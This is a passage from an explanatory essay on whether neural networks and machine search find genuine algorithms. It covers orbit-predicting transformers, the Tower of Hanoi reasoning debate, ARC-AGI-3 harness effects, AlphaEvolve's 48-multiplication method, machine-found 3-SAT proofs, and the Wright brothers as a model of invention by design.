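Some of the strange formulas may have arisen because the positions didn't contain enough information. The sun pulls harder on a heavier planet, but a heavier planet also takes more force to move, so its mass has almost no effect on its orbit. A model that sees only positions therefore can't work out *m*₁. This doesn't explain the failure on our own solar system, because the researchers rescaled the forces along each orbit so that the planet's mass made no difference. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose movements do reveal how heavy they are, and its predictions produced a wrong formula too.

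#### Two ways to predict the same orbit

Different methods can produce accurate predictions, so accuracy alone doesn't identify the law. Suppose one planet orbits a fixed sun of mass *M*, and we record its position **r** at regular intervals Δ*t*.

Newton's method needs only the last two positions. If the planet felt no force, it would repeat its last step, so the next position would be 2**r**ₜ − **r**ₜ₋₁. Gravity pulls it towards the sun, which gives approximately

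**r**ₜ₊₁ = 2**r**ₜ − **r**ₜ₋₁ − (*GM*/|**r**ₜ|³) **r**ₜ Δ*t*².

Kepler's method fits an ellipse to many past positions and predicts that the planet will continue along it, moving faster when it is closer to the sun. A method that instead calculates the force at short intervals gives practically the same positions, so testing a model on more orbits of this kind can't show which method it uses. Testing it on a planet with two suns could, because the planet would no longer follow an ellipse.

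Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, got transformers to learn something close to each method. They first changed how the model receives positions. The earlier model had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins with an arbitrary symbol for each, so it had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and added noise during training, which stopped small errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions the model could see, and tested how well a linear formula could read the force and the shape of the ellipse from its internal values:

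| Past positions visible | *R*² for force | *R*² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

The models that were given more positions predicted better, probably because fitting a whole curve evens out the noise. The most accurate model was therefore not the most Newtonian.

This is a neat demonstration, but Liu and colleagues supplied some of the physics. They tried limiting the model to two positions because they knew that Newton's equation needs only two. Every orbit in their data had the same sun, so the model had no masses to learn. They also read the force from the network but didn't alter that force to see whether the predictions would change accordingly.

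The Kepler-like method shows that a substitute for the underlying law can still be a good algorithm. For a single planet and a fixed sun, fitting an ellipse is a definite procedure that gives the right answer, and it fails only outside that case. The pneumonia detectors, by contrast, relied on something with no medical connection to the disease.

### Word problems with small changes

There is no complete set of rules against which to check everything a general language model does, so researchers often alter a familiar problem instead. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) changed the names and numbers in school word problems from a widely used test but kept the method of solution the same. Accuracy fell when only the numbers changed. It fell much more, by up to 65%, when the problems included an irrelevant remark. For example, one problem mentioned that five of the fruits somebody had picked were smaller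 than average, and some models subtracted those five from the total.

The researchers suggested that the models were imitating reasoning from their training data instead of reasoning logically. Subtracting an irrelevant five looks like following a correlation, since numbers in school problems usually matter, but for the same reason it is a reasonable guess about what the question means, and pupils make similar mistakes. New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, so a lower score doesn't always mean that a model had memorised the old problem. The strongest models of the time lost much less accuracy than the weakest. All the models tested are now about two years old, so their scores are poor evidence about current models.

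### The Tower of Hanoi

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) made puzzles larger instead of changing their details. It tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long working before they answer. One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks on one of three pegs. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A short procedure solves it for any number of disks:

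1. Move all the disks except the largest to the spare peg, using this same procedure.
2. Move the largest disk to the target peg.
3. Move the other disks from the spare peg onto the largest, again using this procedure.

Solving the Tower of Hanoi with *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The models could solve small puzzles, but their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), they also wrote much less working once a puzzle was beyond them. The original researchers took this as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

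#### Output limits, impossible puzzles and code

Critics replied that a model might fail only because it ran out of room for its answer. A revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking* responds that the collapse begins at 100–200 moves, which fit easily within the models' limits. In the Tower of Hanoi, the first mistake also came early, at around move 40 of 255 for eight disks and within about the first 100 of 1,023 for ten. The researchers removed puzzles with more than 12 disks so that answers wouldn't run out of room. This response is convincing for the Tower of Hanoi.

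*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* notes a separate objection, that some of the River Crossing puzzles in the original experiments had no solution. In these puzzles, a group has to cross a river in a small boat without breaking rules about who may be together. Failing to solve an impossible puzzle doesn't show a weakness in reasoning, so those results should not count.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) asked models to solve the Tower of Hanoi by writing a program instead of listing the moves. In preliminary tests, several models, including Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, wrote short programs that solved the puzzle with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. The comment argues that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty because each move follows from a trivial rule.

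These programs show that the models could produce the right algorithm. We can't tell whether they worked it out or recalled it, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and the training text must have contained many solutions. The computer that runs the program also does all the work that the models had struggled with.

#### Slips or missing rules

A model can have the right method and still make mistakes when it applies the method hundreds of times. Suppose it gets each move wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others:

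| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

If a model got about one move in 100 wrong, however long the puzzle, its accuracy would collapse at about seven or eight disks. Its first mistake in a long puzzle would come at about move 100 on average, which matches the result for ten disks. An early first mistake is therefore good evidence that output limits didn't cause the failure, but it doesn't show that the model lacked the method. The eight-disk result fits less well, because a first mistake at move 40 suggests a higher error rate. Occasional slips also don't explain why the models wrote out less reasoning on harder puzzles.

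*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this idea more carefully. The researchers asked models for the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle and labelled the disks in a random order, so that a memorised list of moves would be useless. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, but the decline fitted a formula for the build-up of small random errors. They found the same pattern on another task, where they included detailed instructions in the prompt to rule out the possibility that the models didn't know the method.

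*LEAD* (2026) also gives models the best strategy in advance, for the Tower of Hanoi and for a puzzle about swapping two rows of checkers. Its tests distinguish choosing a wrong move from choosing a right move but then writing down the wrong position. Only the first error suggests that the model isn't following the strategy, so this is more informative than a single score.

If a model makes mistakes on 1% of moves, and the mistakes are random and equally likely at every step, it seems fairer to describe the model as following the procedure unreliably than as not following it. By a strict definition, it isn't carrying out an algorithm at all, but people also make mistakes in long calculations, and we don't usually conclude that they never learned long division. A shortcut would tend to fail on particular kinds of positions, which researchers can test for.

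### New games without instructions

Famous puzzles are a poor test of whether a model can work out rules for itself. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, uses unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and what the goal is. People can solve all the games. The benchmark measures whether a player finishes and how many actions the player needs.

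ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that the model's score depended heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, where it can carry forward only the notes it selects. It scored 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

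TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which used the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a large difference.

The amount of reasoning also affects the score. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at its "low" setting and 62.7% at its maximum. On the Provider Adapter harness, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, depending on the setting. Someone who had tested the same weights only at the low setting on the Standard harness might have concluded that the model couldn't work out the rules of most games.

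ARC Prize also tested about 500 members of the public. On 96% of levels, Astra used fewer actions with the Provider Adapter harness than the median person who completed the level. OpenAI's launch page quotes ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt as calling this "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra has reached artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill as efficiently as a human. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike many problems outside the benchmark.

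#### What the scores reveal about method

These results are strong evidence against a lookup table of known solutions, which wouldn't help with games the model hasn't seen, and against blind trial and error, which would take many more actions. Training on similar games might have helped, but Astra would still have to work out which rules apply to the game it is playing.

The scores don't show which method Astra used, just as accurate orbit predictions don't show that a model has learned Newton's law. Astra's notes are more useful for that. It wrote them in its own shorthand. For example, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" is a plan for adjusting coloured mechanisms in a particular order. Other notes recorded positions, rules and unfinished plans. On the Standard harness, the model can use these notes when it chooses later moves, so they are better evidence than Claude's after-the-fact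 description of carrying digits. A stronger test would be to change a rule in the notes and check whether the moves change to match.

On the Provider Adapter harness, researchers cannot see some of the information that Astra carries forward, so they have less evidence about how the model achieved the best score.

In a separate test, ARC Prize used a harness called PRO-LONG that lets the model write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find a path, then added programs for combat and for moving guards. Another program compared its predictions with what happened in the game. People had no such tools when they played, so their results aren't comparable with Astra's. But anyone can read these programs, run them on a new maze and look for cases where they fail, which is much harder to do with the weights that produced them.

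## New algorithms found by machine search

Some systems use a trained model to search for algorithms written as readable programs. People can check such a program and run it without the model, and they don't need to interpret the model's weights to see that it is an algorithm. But the program doesn't show how the model helped to find it.

### How to save a multiplication

The best-known example is matrix multiplication. To multiply a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by one with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the school method combines each row of the first with each column of the second. The top-left entry of the answer is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19, and the others are 22, 43 and 50. Each of the four entries takes two multiplications, so the whole calculation takes eight.

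In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. If the first matrix has rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*) and the second has rows (*e*, *f*) and (*g*, *h*), the seven products are:

| Product | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| *P*₁ | (*a* + *d*)(*e* + *h*) | 5 × 13 = 65 |
| *P*₂ | (*c* + *d*)*e* | 7 × 5 = 35 |
| *P*₃ | *a*(*f* − *h*) | 1 × −2 = −2 |
| *P*₄ | *d*(*g* − *e*) | 4 × 2 = 8 |
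| *P*₅ | (*a* + *b*)*h* | 3 × 8 = 24 |
| *P*₆ | (*c* − *a*)(*e* + *f*) | 2 × 11 = 22 |
| *P*₇ | (*b* − *d*)(*g* + *h*) | −2 × 15 = −30 |

Additions and subtractions then give the four entries:

- Top left: *P*₁ + *P*₄ − *P*₅ + *P*₇ = 19
- Top right: *P*₃ + *P*₅ = 22
- Bottom left: *P*₂ + *P*₄ = 43
- Bottom right: *P*₁ − *P*₂ + *P*₃ + *P*₆ = 50

For single numbers, the extra additions outweigh the saved multiplication. But the formulas also work when the letters stand for matrices, which take much longer to multiply than to add. We can split a 4×4 matrix into four 2×2 blocks. Strassen's method then needs seven multiplications of blocks, each of which takes seven multiplications of numbers, so 49 in total instead of 64.

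A method for multiplying small matrices can be applied repeatedly to larger ones only if it never swaps the order of a multiplication, because *AB* and *BA* are usually different for matrices. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) notes that people already had 4×4 methods with fewer than 49 multiplications, but couldn't apply them repeatedly to larger matrices.

Such a method is easy to check. Each product in a 4×4 method has 48 coefficients: 16 for the first matrix, 16 for the second, and 16 that determine how the product contributes to the answer. A computer can multiply out the formulas and compare 4,096 numbers with the correct ones. If they all match, the method is right for every pair of 4×4 matrices. Finding a good method is much harder. Even for 3×3 matrices, nobody knows the minimum number of multiplications needed, though the best known method takes 23.

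### From 49 to 48

In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaTensor turned the search for faster matrix multiplication into a game in which a neural network chose one product per move, with the goal of finishing in as few moves as possible. It found a method for 4×4 matrices that uses 47 multiplications, but only in arithmetic modulo 2, where adding and subtracting give the same result and more terms can therefore cancel. The record for ordinary numbers stayed at 49.

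AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to edit programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection. The language models supply the variation, and an evaluator, a program that scores candidates, does the selecting. It works like this:

1. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that the system may change, and writes the evaluator.
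2. The system picks an earlier program to improve, along with a few others for inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
3. A language model proposes edits to the code.
4. The system applies the edits and runs the new program. The evaluator scores it, often on easy tests first so that bad programs drop out early.
5. The new program goes into a database, which favours high scores but also keeps some variety. The loop then returns to step 2.

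The language models edited a program, and that program found the 48 products by gradient descent, adjusting the coefficients until the formulas reproduced matrix multiplication. The evaluator recorded the smallest number of products the program reached and how often it reached that number from different random starts.

Over 15 rounds of edits, the models added random noise, occasional random replacement of values, and a penalty that pulls coefficients towards multiples of one half. The system then rounded the coefficients to make the result exact. One method it found multiplies two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications.

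Here gradient descent adjusted the coefficients of the algorithm, so the result was readable, unlike the weights that neural networks learn by the same method.

The reduction is small, but it grows with the size of the matrices. Multiplying two 1,024×1,024 matrices with a 4×4 method takes five levels of recursion. This requires about 282 million multiplications with Strassen's method and 255 million with the new one, or 10% fewer.

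A month later, Dumas (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, removed the need for complex numbers. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) has since offered a version with better numerical accuracy. The records for methods that work on blocks are now:

| Method | Multiplications for 4×4 | Where it works |
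|---|---|---|
| School method | 64 | Everywhere |
| Strassen, applied twice | 49 | Everywhere |
| AlphaTensor | 47 | Arithmetic modulo 2 |
| AlphaEvolve | 48 | Complex numbers, and so also ordinary ones |
| Dumas | 48 | Everywhere except modulo 2 and similar systems |

Searches without neural networks have also found better algorithms. Within days of AlphaTensor's publication, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer took its method for 5×5 matrices modulo 2, which needed 96 multiplications, and reduced it to 95 by a series of transformations that kept it correct. AlphaEvolve improved the record for 14 sizes of matrix, but for 5×5 matrices of ordinary numbers it only matched the record of 93 multiplications, which Moosbauer and Michael Poole had set, also without a neural network.

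### Programs that are only heuristics

A readable program isn't necessarily an algorithm in the strict sense. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, worked on the cap set problem, which is to find the largest number of points that can be chosen from a grid without any three forming a line. Every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2, and three points form a line if each coordinate is the same in all three or different in all three. FunSearch evolved a short function that gives every point a priority. A fixed program then goes through the points in order of priority and keeps each one that doesn't complete a line.

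In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 of the grid's 6,561 points, beating the previous record of 496. The evaluator could confirm that the set contained no lines, but nothing guarantees that 512 is the maximum, so the priority function is a heuristic.

AlphaEvolve also found a heuristic for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. For each machine, it calculates the share of the free processing power that the job would use (*p*) and the share of the free memory (*m*). The job goes to the machine with the highest score, calculated as −(*p* + *m* + *m*/*p* + *p*/*m*). A machine scores −3 if the job would use half of each, and −5.25 if it would use 80% of the processing power and 20% of the memory, which would leave memory that few other jobs could use. Novikov and colleagues report that the heuristic recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. Google preferred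 it to a neural network partly because engineers can read and debug it.

The algorithms a search finds therefore depend on what its evaluator rewards. The matrix evaluator accepted only exact methods, while the data-centre evaluator rewarded good average performance on past workloads.

#### How new were the sorting routines?

DeepMind's AlphaDev (2023) searched for short sequences of machine instructions that sort a few items. It found a routine that sorts three items in 17 instructions instead of 18. The routine could drop an instruction because earlier steps had already ensured that *B* was no larger than *C*, so the smallest of *A*, *B* and *C* was the smaller of *A* and *B*. The maintainers of LLVM's C++ standard library adopted several of AlphaDev's routines, so a great many programs would use them.

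Critics doubted that this amounted to discovering new algorithms. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a machine learning researcher, reported that GPT-4 suggested the same deletion when he showed it the original code. Cassio Neri presented a better routine for three items in *Shorter and Faster than Sort3AlphaDev*. Whether the algorithms count as new depends on how much detail an algorithm includes, as with the clock and pizza methods for modular addition. The instructions were new to the library but followed an overall plan for sorting that it already used.

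### Algorithms that nobody can test by running them

Running a program can't show that it works for inputs of every size, so that claim needs a proof. Many recent machine-found proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a machine-found algorithm for 3-SAT, a classic problem in computer science. The task in 3-SAT is to find out whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition has a form such as "*x* or *y* or not *z*". The obvious method tries all 2ⁿ choices for *n* variables. The exponential time hypothesis is the conjecture that every method takes at least about 2^(ε*n*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed ε above zero.

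*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) says both algorithms refute this, because they count all solutions in 2^O(*n* log log *n*/√log *n*) steps. If we ignore the hidden constant, the exponent is 97% of *n* for a million variables and 13% for 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables. This share falls toward zero as *n* grows, so it eventually drops below any fixed ε.

Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, explains how Anthropic's version gets there:

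1. It turns the formula into a network in which every pair of nodes shares a string of bits. Each node has a table that gives a number for every combination of its strings. Multiplying the nodes' numbers, and adding up the results for all possible strings, gives the number of solutions.
2. The two ends of each connection must agree on their string. The algorithm rewrites these tests as a sum of terms, some with minus signs, each of which is cheap to calculate in its own order.
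3. It merges groups of nodes and applies the same method to the smaller network.

Like Strassen's method, this algorithm uses terms that cancel and applies the same trick repeatedly. But it will never be useful in practice. Majdoddin calculates that the original bound beats the best known methods only above 2³³'⁸⁵⁸ conditions, in the favourable case where there are as many conditions as variables. His improvements, which he developed with Claude, lower this threshold to about 2⁴²⁰, which is still far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe.

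The 3-SAT algorithms are algorithms in the strict sense if their proofs are correct. The data-centre rule, by contrast, works well in practice but has no guarantee.

Experts seem increasingly willing to believe the proofs, but papers still describe them differently. Brunner and colleagues treat the refutation as established and show that many results that relied on the hypothesis survive in a slightly weaker form. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) says only that the two preprints "claim" to refute the hypothesis. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reported in October that two of the hypothesis's originators, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, would review OpenAI's work with Ryan Williams of MIT. They warned people not to take their involvement as certification.

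#### What computers have verified

The 3-SAT result followed a much larger release on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, grouped into 372 families of results. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

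Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version by late November. An OpenAI representative had earlier said that about 50% were published without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. The figures are not quite consistent, perhaps because OpenAI also counts other kinds of checking.

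OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because a sign error in one also affected the other two, and it revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but worries about the proofs without a Lean version.

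A Lean check is very strong evidence for the exact statement written in Lean, but that statement may differ from the one in the paper. For example, Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the Lean version of OpenAI's 3-SAT proof establishes a slightly weaker time limit than the paper does, although the weaker limit still refutes the exponential time hypothesis.

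OpenAI gave both a written proof and a Lean proof for its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. Anders Hansen and his team at Cambridge found that the two don't match. Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a valid solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

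Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had found solutions already in the literature, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports.

### How much the model contributes

A correct algorithm reveals little about the system that found it, because a good evaluator can make up for a poor source of ideas. If only one proposal in a million is an improvement, a system that tests ten million will almost certainly find at least one, and the evaluator will discard the failures. On this sceptical reading, machine discovery is mostly large-scale trial and error, and people supply the most important part when they write the evaluator.

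Several facts support the sceptics. FunSearch needed millions of proposals, and larger language models didn't improve its results. The searches by Kauers, Moosbauer and Poole worked without a language model. Google DeepMind (2025) calls AlphaEvolve's starting point for the matrix problem a minimal code skeleton, but that skeleton already contained a standard gradient-descent search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions.

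Companies also tend to publish successes without fully reporting their failures. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results, all with Lean proofs, and put the total cost of the tokens needed to find them at about $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had tried without success. Sutherland wants the company to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve in the October release.

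Defenders can reply that mathematicians also search and abandon most of their ideas, yet we don't conclude that they have no method. Blind guessing has no realistic chance of success on these problems. A method that multiplies 4×4 matrices using 48 products has 2,304 coefficients. Even if each could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10¹⁰⁹⁹ combinations, so something must be narrowing the search a great deal.

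#### Replacing or weakening the model

Changing one part of the system at a time is the best way to find out what narrows the search. Novikov and colleagues did this with AlphaEvolve on the matrix problem. In one version, they used only a small language model. In another, they kept the original models but gave them the same starting program every time, so the models couldn't build on earlier successes. Both versions did significantly worse than the full system, as did versions that had less information in the prompt or could change only part of the program.

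The language model and the accumulated results therefore both matter. AlphaEvolve needed only thousands of proposals, while FunSearch needed millions, but the two systems differed in many other ways, so the reduction can't be attributed to better models alone.

*CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open system that used freely available models and matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. This suggests a good search loop doesn't depend on one company's best model, though the open models may have been no weaker than the Gemini 2.0 models AlphaEvolve used.

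None of these comparisons replaced the language model with random edits. The closest equivalent is older work on evolving programs, in which people wrote the rules for changing the code by hand. Novikov and colleagues argue that such rules are hard to design and often miss what matters in a particular field, and that a language model can use information from its training instead.

In the matrix search, the model's edits included adding noise and penalising values that aren't close to whole numbers, which an experienced engineer might also try. These techniques make success more likely without guaranteeing it, so the model seems to contribute good heuristics for writing search programs. The heuristics are much better than chance, but they aren't evidence that the model has a general method for finding algorithms. To establish that it has one, researchers would have to examine the network itself,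 as they have done for arithmetic.

#### Old tools in new places

Pure trial and error is a less plausible explanation for the proofs of 2026, because a long argument has few intermediate scores to guide a search. Trying many times still helps. Scientific American describes a prompt instructing OpenAI's model to divide its work among up to 64 agents running in parallel, partly to catch false proofs.

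Specialists who have studied individual proofs often recognise the techniques used. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how often the same distance can occur between points. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reported that the model used existing tools, though apparently they hadn't been used on this problem before. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, said the model "just executed like an amazing mathematician". The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood thought people had probably made less progress because they believed the conjecture was true.

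Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, is more critical of a later proof by GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* reports that he assumes earlier papers strongly influenced the proof and complains that it doesn't cite them.

One of the ten results from August allows a rough comparison between models. Yuen writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the proof starts where his own 2016 paper left off and gets past the limits of his strategy. A month earlier, he had tried GPT-5.5 on the same problem without much progress. This isn't a controlled test, because OpenAI may have spent far more effort on the problem than he did. But both attempts could draw on his paper, so having it to build on evidently wasn't enough.

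OpenAI also published the model's account of its thinking for each of the ten results. These accounts may help mathematicians follow the proofs, but they are uncertain evidence of how the network found the proofs, for the same reason that Claude's description of carrying digits is uncertain evidence of how it adds. In an AFP interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, Impagliazzo, whose hypothesis the 3-SAT algorithms appear to have refuted, said he would have preferred the discovery to come from a person who could explain their thought process. He said this process is often worth more than the solution, and that access to the model itself is the closest available substitute.

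## Invention as the design of a method

Impagliazzo would have preferred a discoverer who could explain their thinking, and many people expect the same of an inventor. The design view of invention requires a method whose steps explain how it reaches the goal. This view has no standard statement, and its parts come from several authors. Herbert Simon, an economist who helped found artificial intelligence, described how people search for a method that meets a goal. Gary Bradshaw, a psychologist, used the Wright brothers to argue that inventors do better when they know what each part of an invention has to do.

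### Discovery as a guided search

Simon held that anyone who works out a course of action to turn an existing situation into a preferred one is designing. This includes a doctor choosing a treatment as well as an engineer.

Simon also thought that discovery follows methods that people can study. His paper *Does Scientific Discovery Have a Logic?* (1973) opens with the philosopher Karl Popper's claim, made early in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, that scientific discovery has no logic. Popper thought logic applied to testing theories but not to thinking them up. Simon answered that scientists think up theories by heuristic search, which means using rules of thumb to choose which possibilities to try next. He thought people use the same process to choose chess moves or solve the Tower of Hanoi.

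Simon, Pat Langley and others wrote a family of programs called BACON that search for laws in this way. Suppose the data are each planet's distance from the sun (*D*) and the time it takes to orbit (*P*), both measured relative to Earth's. To find the law relating them, BACON needs only two rules of thumb. It considers the ratio of two quantities if they rise together, and their product if one rises as the other falls.

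| Planet | *D* | *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.52 | 1.88 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

A planet's distance from the sun, *D*, and its orbital period, *P*, rise together, so the program computes *D*/*P*. This ratio falls as *D* rises, so the program multiplies the two and gets *D*²/*P*. That rises as *D*/*P* falls, so it multiplies those and gets *D*³/*P*², which is the same for every planet, as Kepler's third law states.

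The rules save BACON from trying every possible formula, although people had already chosen the two quantities that matter. The program has a goal and a method for reaching it, and can find a correct law without explaining why it holds. Newton's theory of gravity provides that explanation.

### How the Wright brothers divided the problem

*The Invention of the Airplane* (Bradshaw and Lienert, 1991) applied Simon's account to invention, to ask why the Wright brothers progressed so rapidly when almost nobody else did. Of 39 craft that other inventors tested up to 1906, only four flew farther than 300 feet (about 90 metres). By 1905 the Wrights were flying 24 miles. Bradshaw's *The Tale of the Airplane* reports that the rivals' results did not improve steadily in the years before 1906, and that a new craft often flew worse than the one it replaced.

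Most of the Wright brothers' rivals built a whole craft, flew it and then changed something. Octave Chanute built a glider in 1896 with six pairs of movable wings and kept rearranging them. Bradshaw and Lienert list nine features that early inventors varied, such as the number of wings and the position of the tail, and calculate that these allow at least 12,960,000 designs. A test flight gives very little guidance about which design to try next. If a glider flies 80 feet, the inventor can't tell how much of that distance is due to the wings, the tail or the wind.

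The Wrights worked on one function at a time:

- **Control.** In 1899 they built a five-foot kite to test whether twisting the wings would stop a craft from rolling. It worked, and they were so confident in the result that they mostly flew their 1900 glider with the wing-twisting controls tied off.
- **Lift.** Their gliders of 1900 and 1901 produced less lift than they had calculated. They stopped building gliders for a while, built wind tunnels and measured about 50 wing shapes in three weeks. (Bradshaw's later account puts the number between 80 and 200.)
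- **Thrust.** They worked out that a propeller is a kind of moving wing, and went back to the wind tunnel to find a good shape for one.

Four of the nine features describe the wing and allow 2,000 different wings. The other five allow 6,480 arrangements. Testing wings and arrangements separately would take at most 8,480 trials instead of nearly 13 million, and each bad wing would rule out 6,480 aircraft at once. This works only if the parts don't interfere much with each other. An English inventor called Phillips built a craft with about 196 small wings, and the front ones spoiled the airflow over those behind, which a test of one wing alone would not have revealed.

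The Wrights also knew how good each part had to be. Bradshaw, in *Invention and Artificial Intelligence* (2005), gives the example of an 80-kilogram pilot on a 45-kilogram glider, whose wings must lift 125 kilograms. The brothers could use an existing formula to predict the lift of a full-sized wing from a model a couple of inches long. Lift is proportional to area, so a model at one-fiftieth scale has 1/2,500 of the area and needs to lift about 50 grams in the same wind. Once a wing met the requirement, they could stop looking for a better one.

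#### How much explanation an inventor needs

This account is persuasive, but it explains one case in hindsight. Bradshaw and Lienert reject teamwork, tight budgets and skilled construction as explanations because some rivals shared them. They accept that the Wrights' interest in actively controlling the craft was unusual, and its effect is hard to separate from that of their method. Philip Johnson-Laird's *Flying bicycles* (2005) emphasises the brothers' analogies, such as using their model of a wing to develop a theory of propellers, and their skill at diagnosing faults. It argues that psychological theories of the time, and the programs based on them, didn't account for this kind of reasoning.

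The Wrights' own explanation of their aircraft was also incomplete. They had little theory to tell them which wing shapes to try, and the necessary mathematics came only after aeroplanes were in practical use. If inventing something required a full theory of why it works, the Wrights wouldn't count as the inventors of the aeroplane. A more reasonable requirement is that inventors know what each part is for, how well it has to work and whether it does.

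That knowledge made a practical difference. The French inventor Robert Esnault-Pelterie built what he considered a perfect copy of a Wright glider, and its failure convinced Europeans that the brothers were bluffing. Rivals made rapid progress after 1906, when the Wrights' patent and other publications described how their craft worked.

### A written algorithm, a trained network and a program found by search

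A hand-written algorithm fits the design view easily. For example, the method of comparing whole numbers by counting their digits has a goal and definite steps, and we can explain why it works. The smallest four-digit number is 1,000 and the largest three-digit number is 999, and the same pattern holds at every length, so a number with more digits is always larger.

A trained network is harder to classify. Nanda and colleagues chose the task, modular addition, and the training procedure, but they didn't work out a method for adding. The trained network used one before anybody could explain it, and the researchers identified it afterwards by analysing the network. On the design view, training alone didn't count as inventing that method, although designing the training procedure may have been a different kind of invention. Nobody can yet explain the methods behind most of what large language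 models do.

A program found by search falls between these cases. Checking AlphaEvolve's formulas for multiplying 4×4 matrices proves that they work, but gives little insight into why 48 multiplications are enough. Google's engineers can better explain the data-centre rule AlphaEvolve found, because they can see from its formula that it prioritises machines that a job would leave with a balanced mix of spare resources.

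#### Why training doesn't fail as the rivals did

In training, the loss measures only how well the whole network did, much as the Wrights' rivals measured only how far the whole craft flew. If Bradshaw is right that testing whole craft leads to little progress, we might expect the same of training.

Gradient descent avoids the problem by calculating how a small change to each weight would affect the loss. No inventor could calculate from one flight how much farther a glider would have gone with each wing moved slightly. These calculations give detailed guidance about what to change, so no one has to divide the task into functions first. On parity problems with many relevant bits, the guidance becomes too weak to use, and training stalls.

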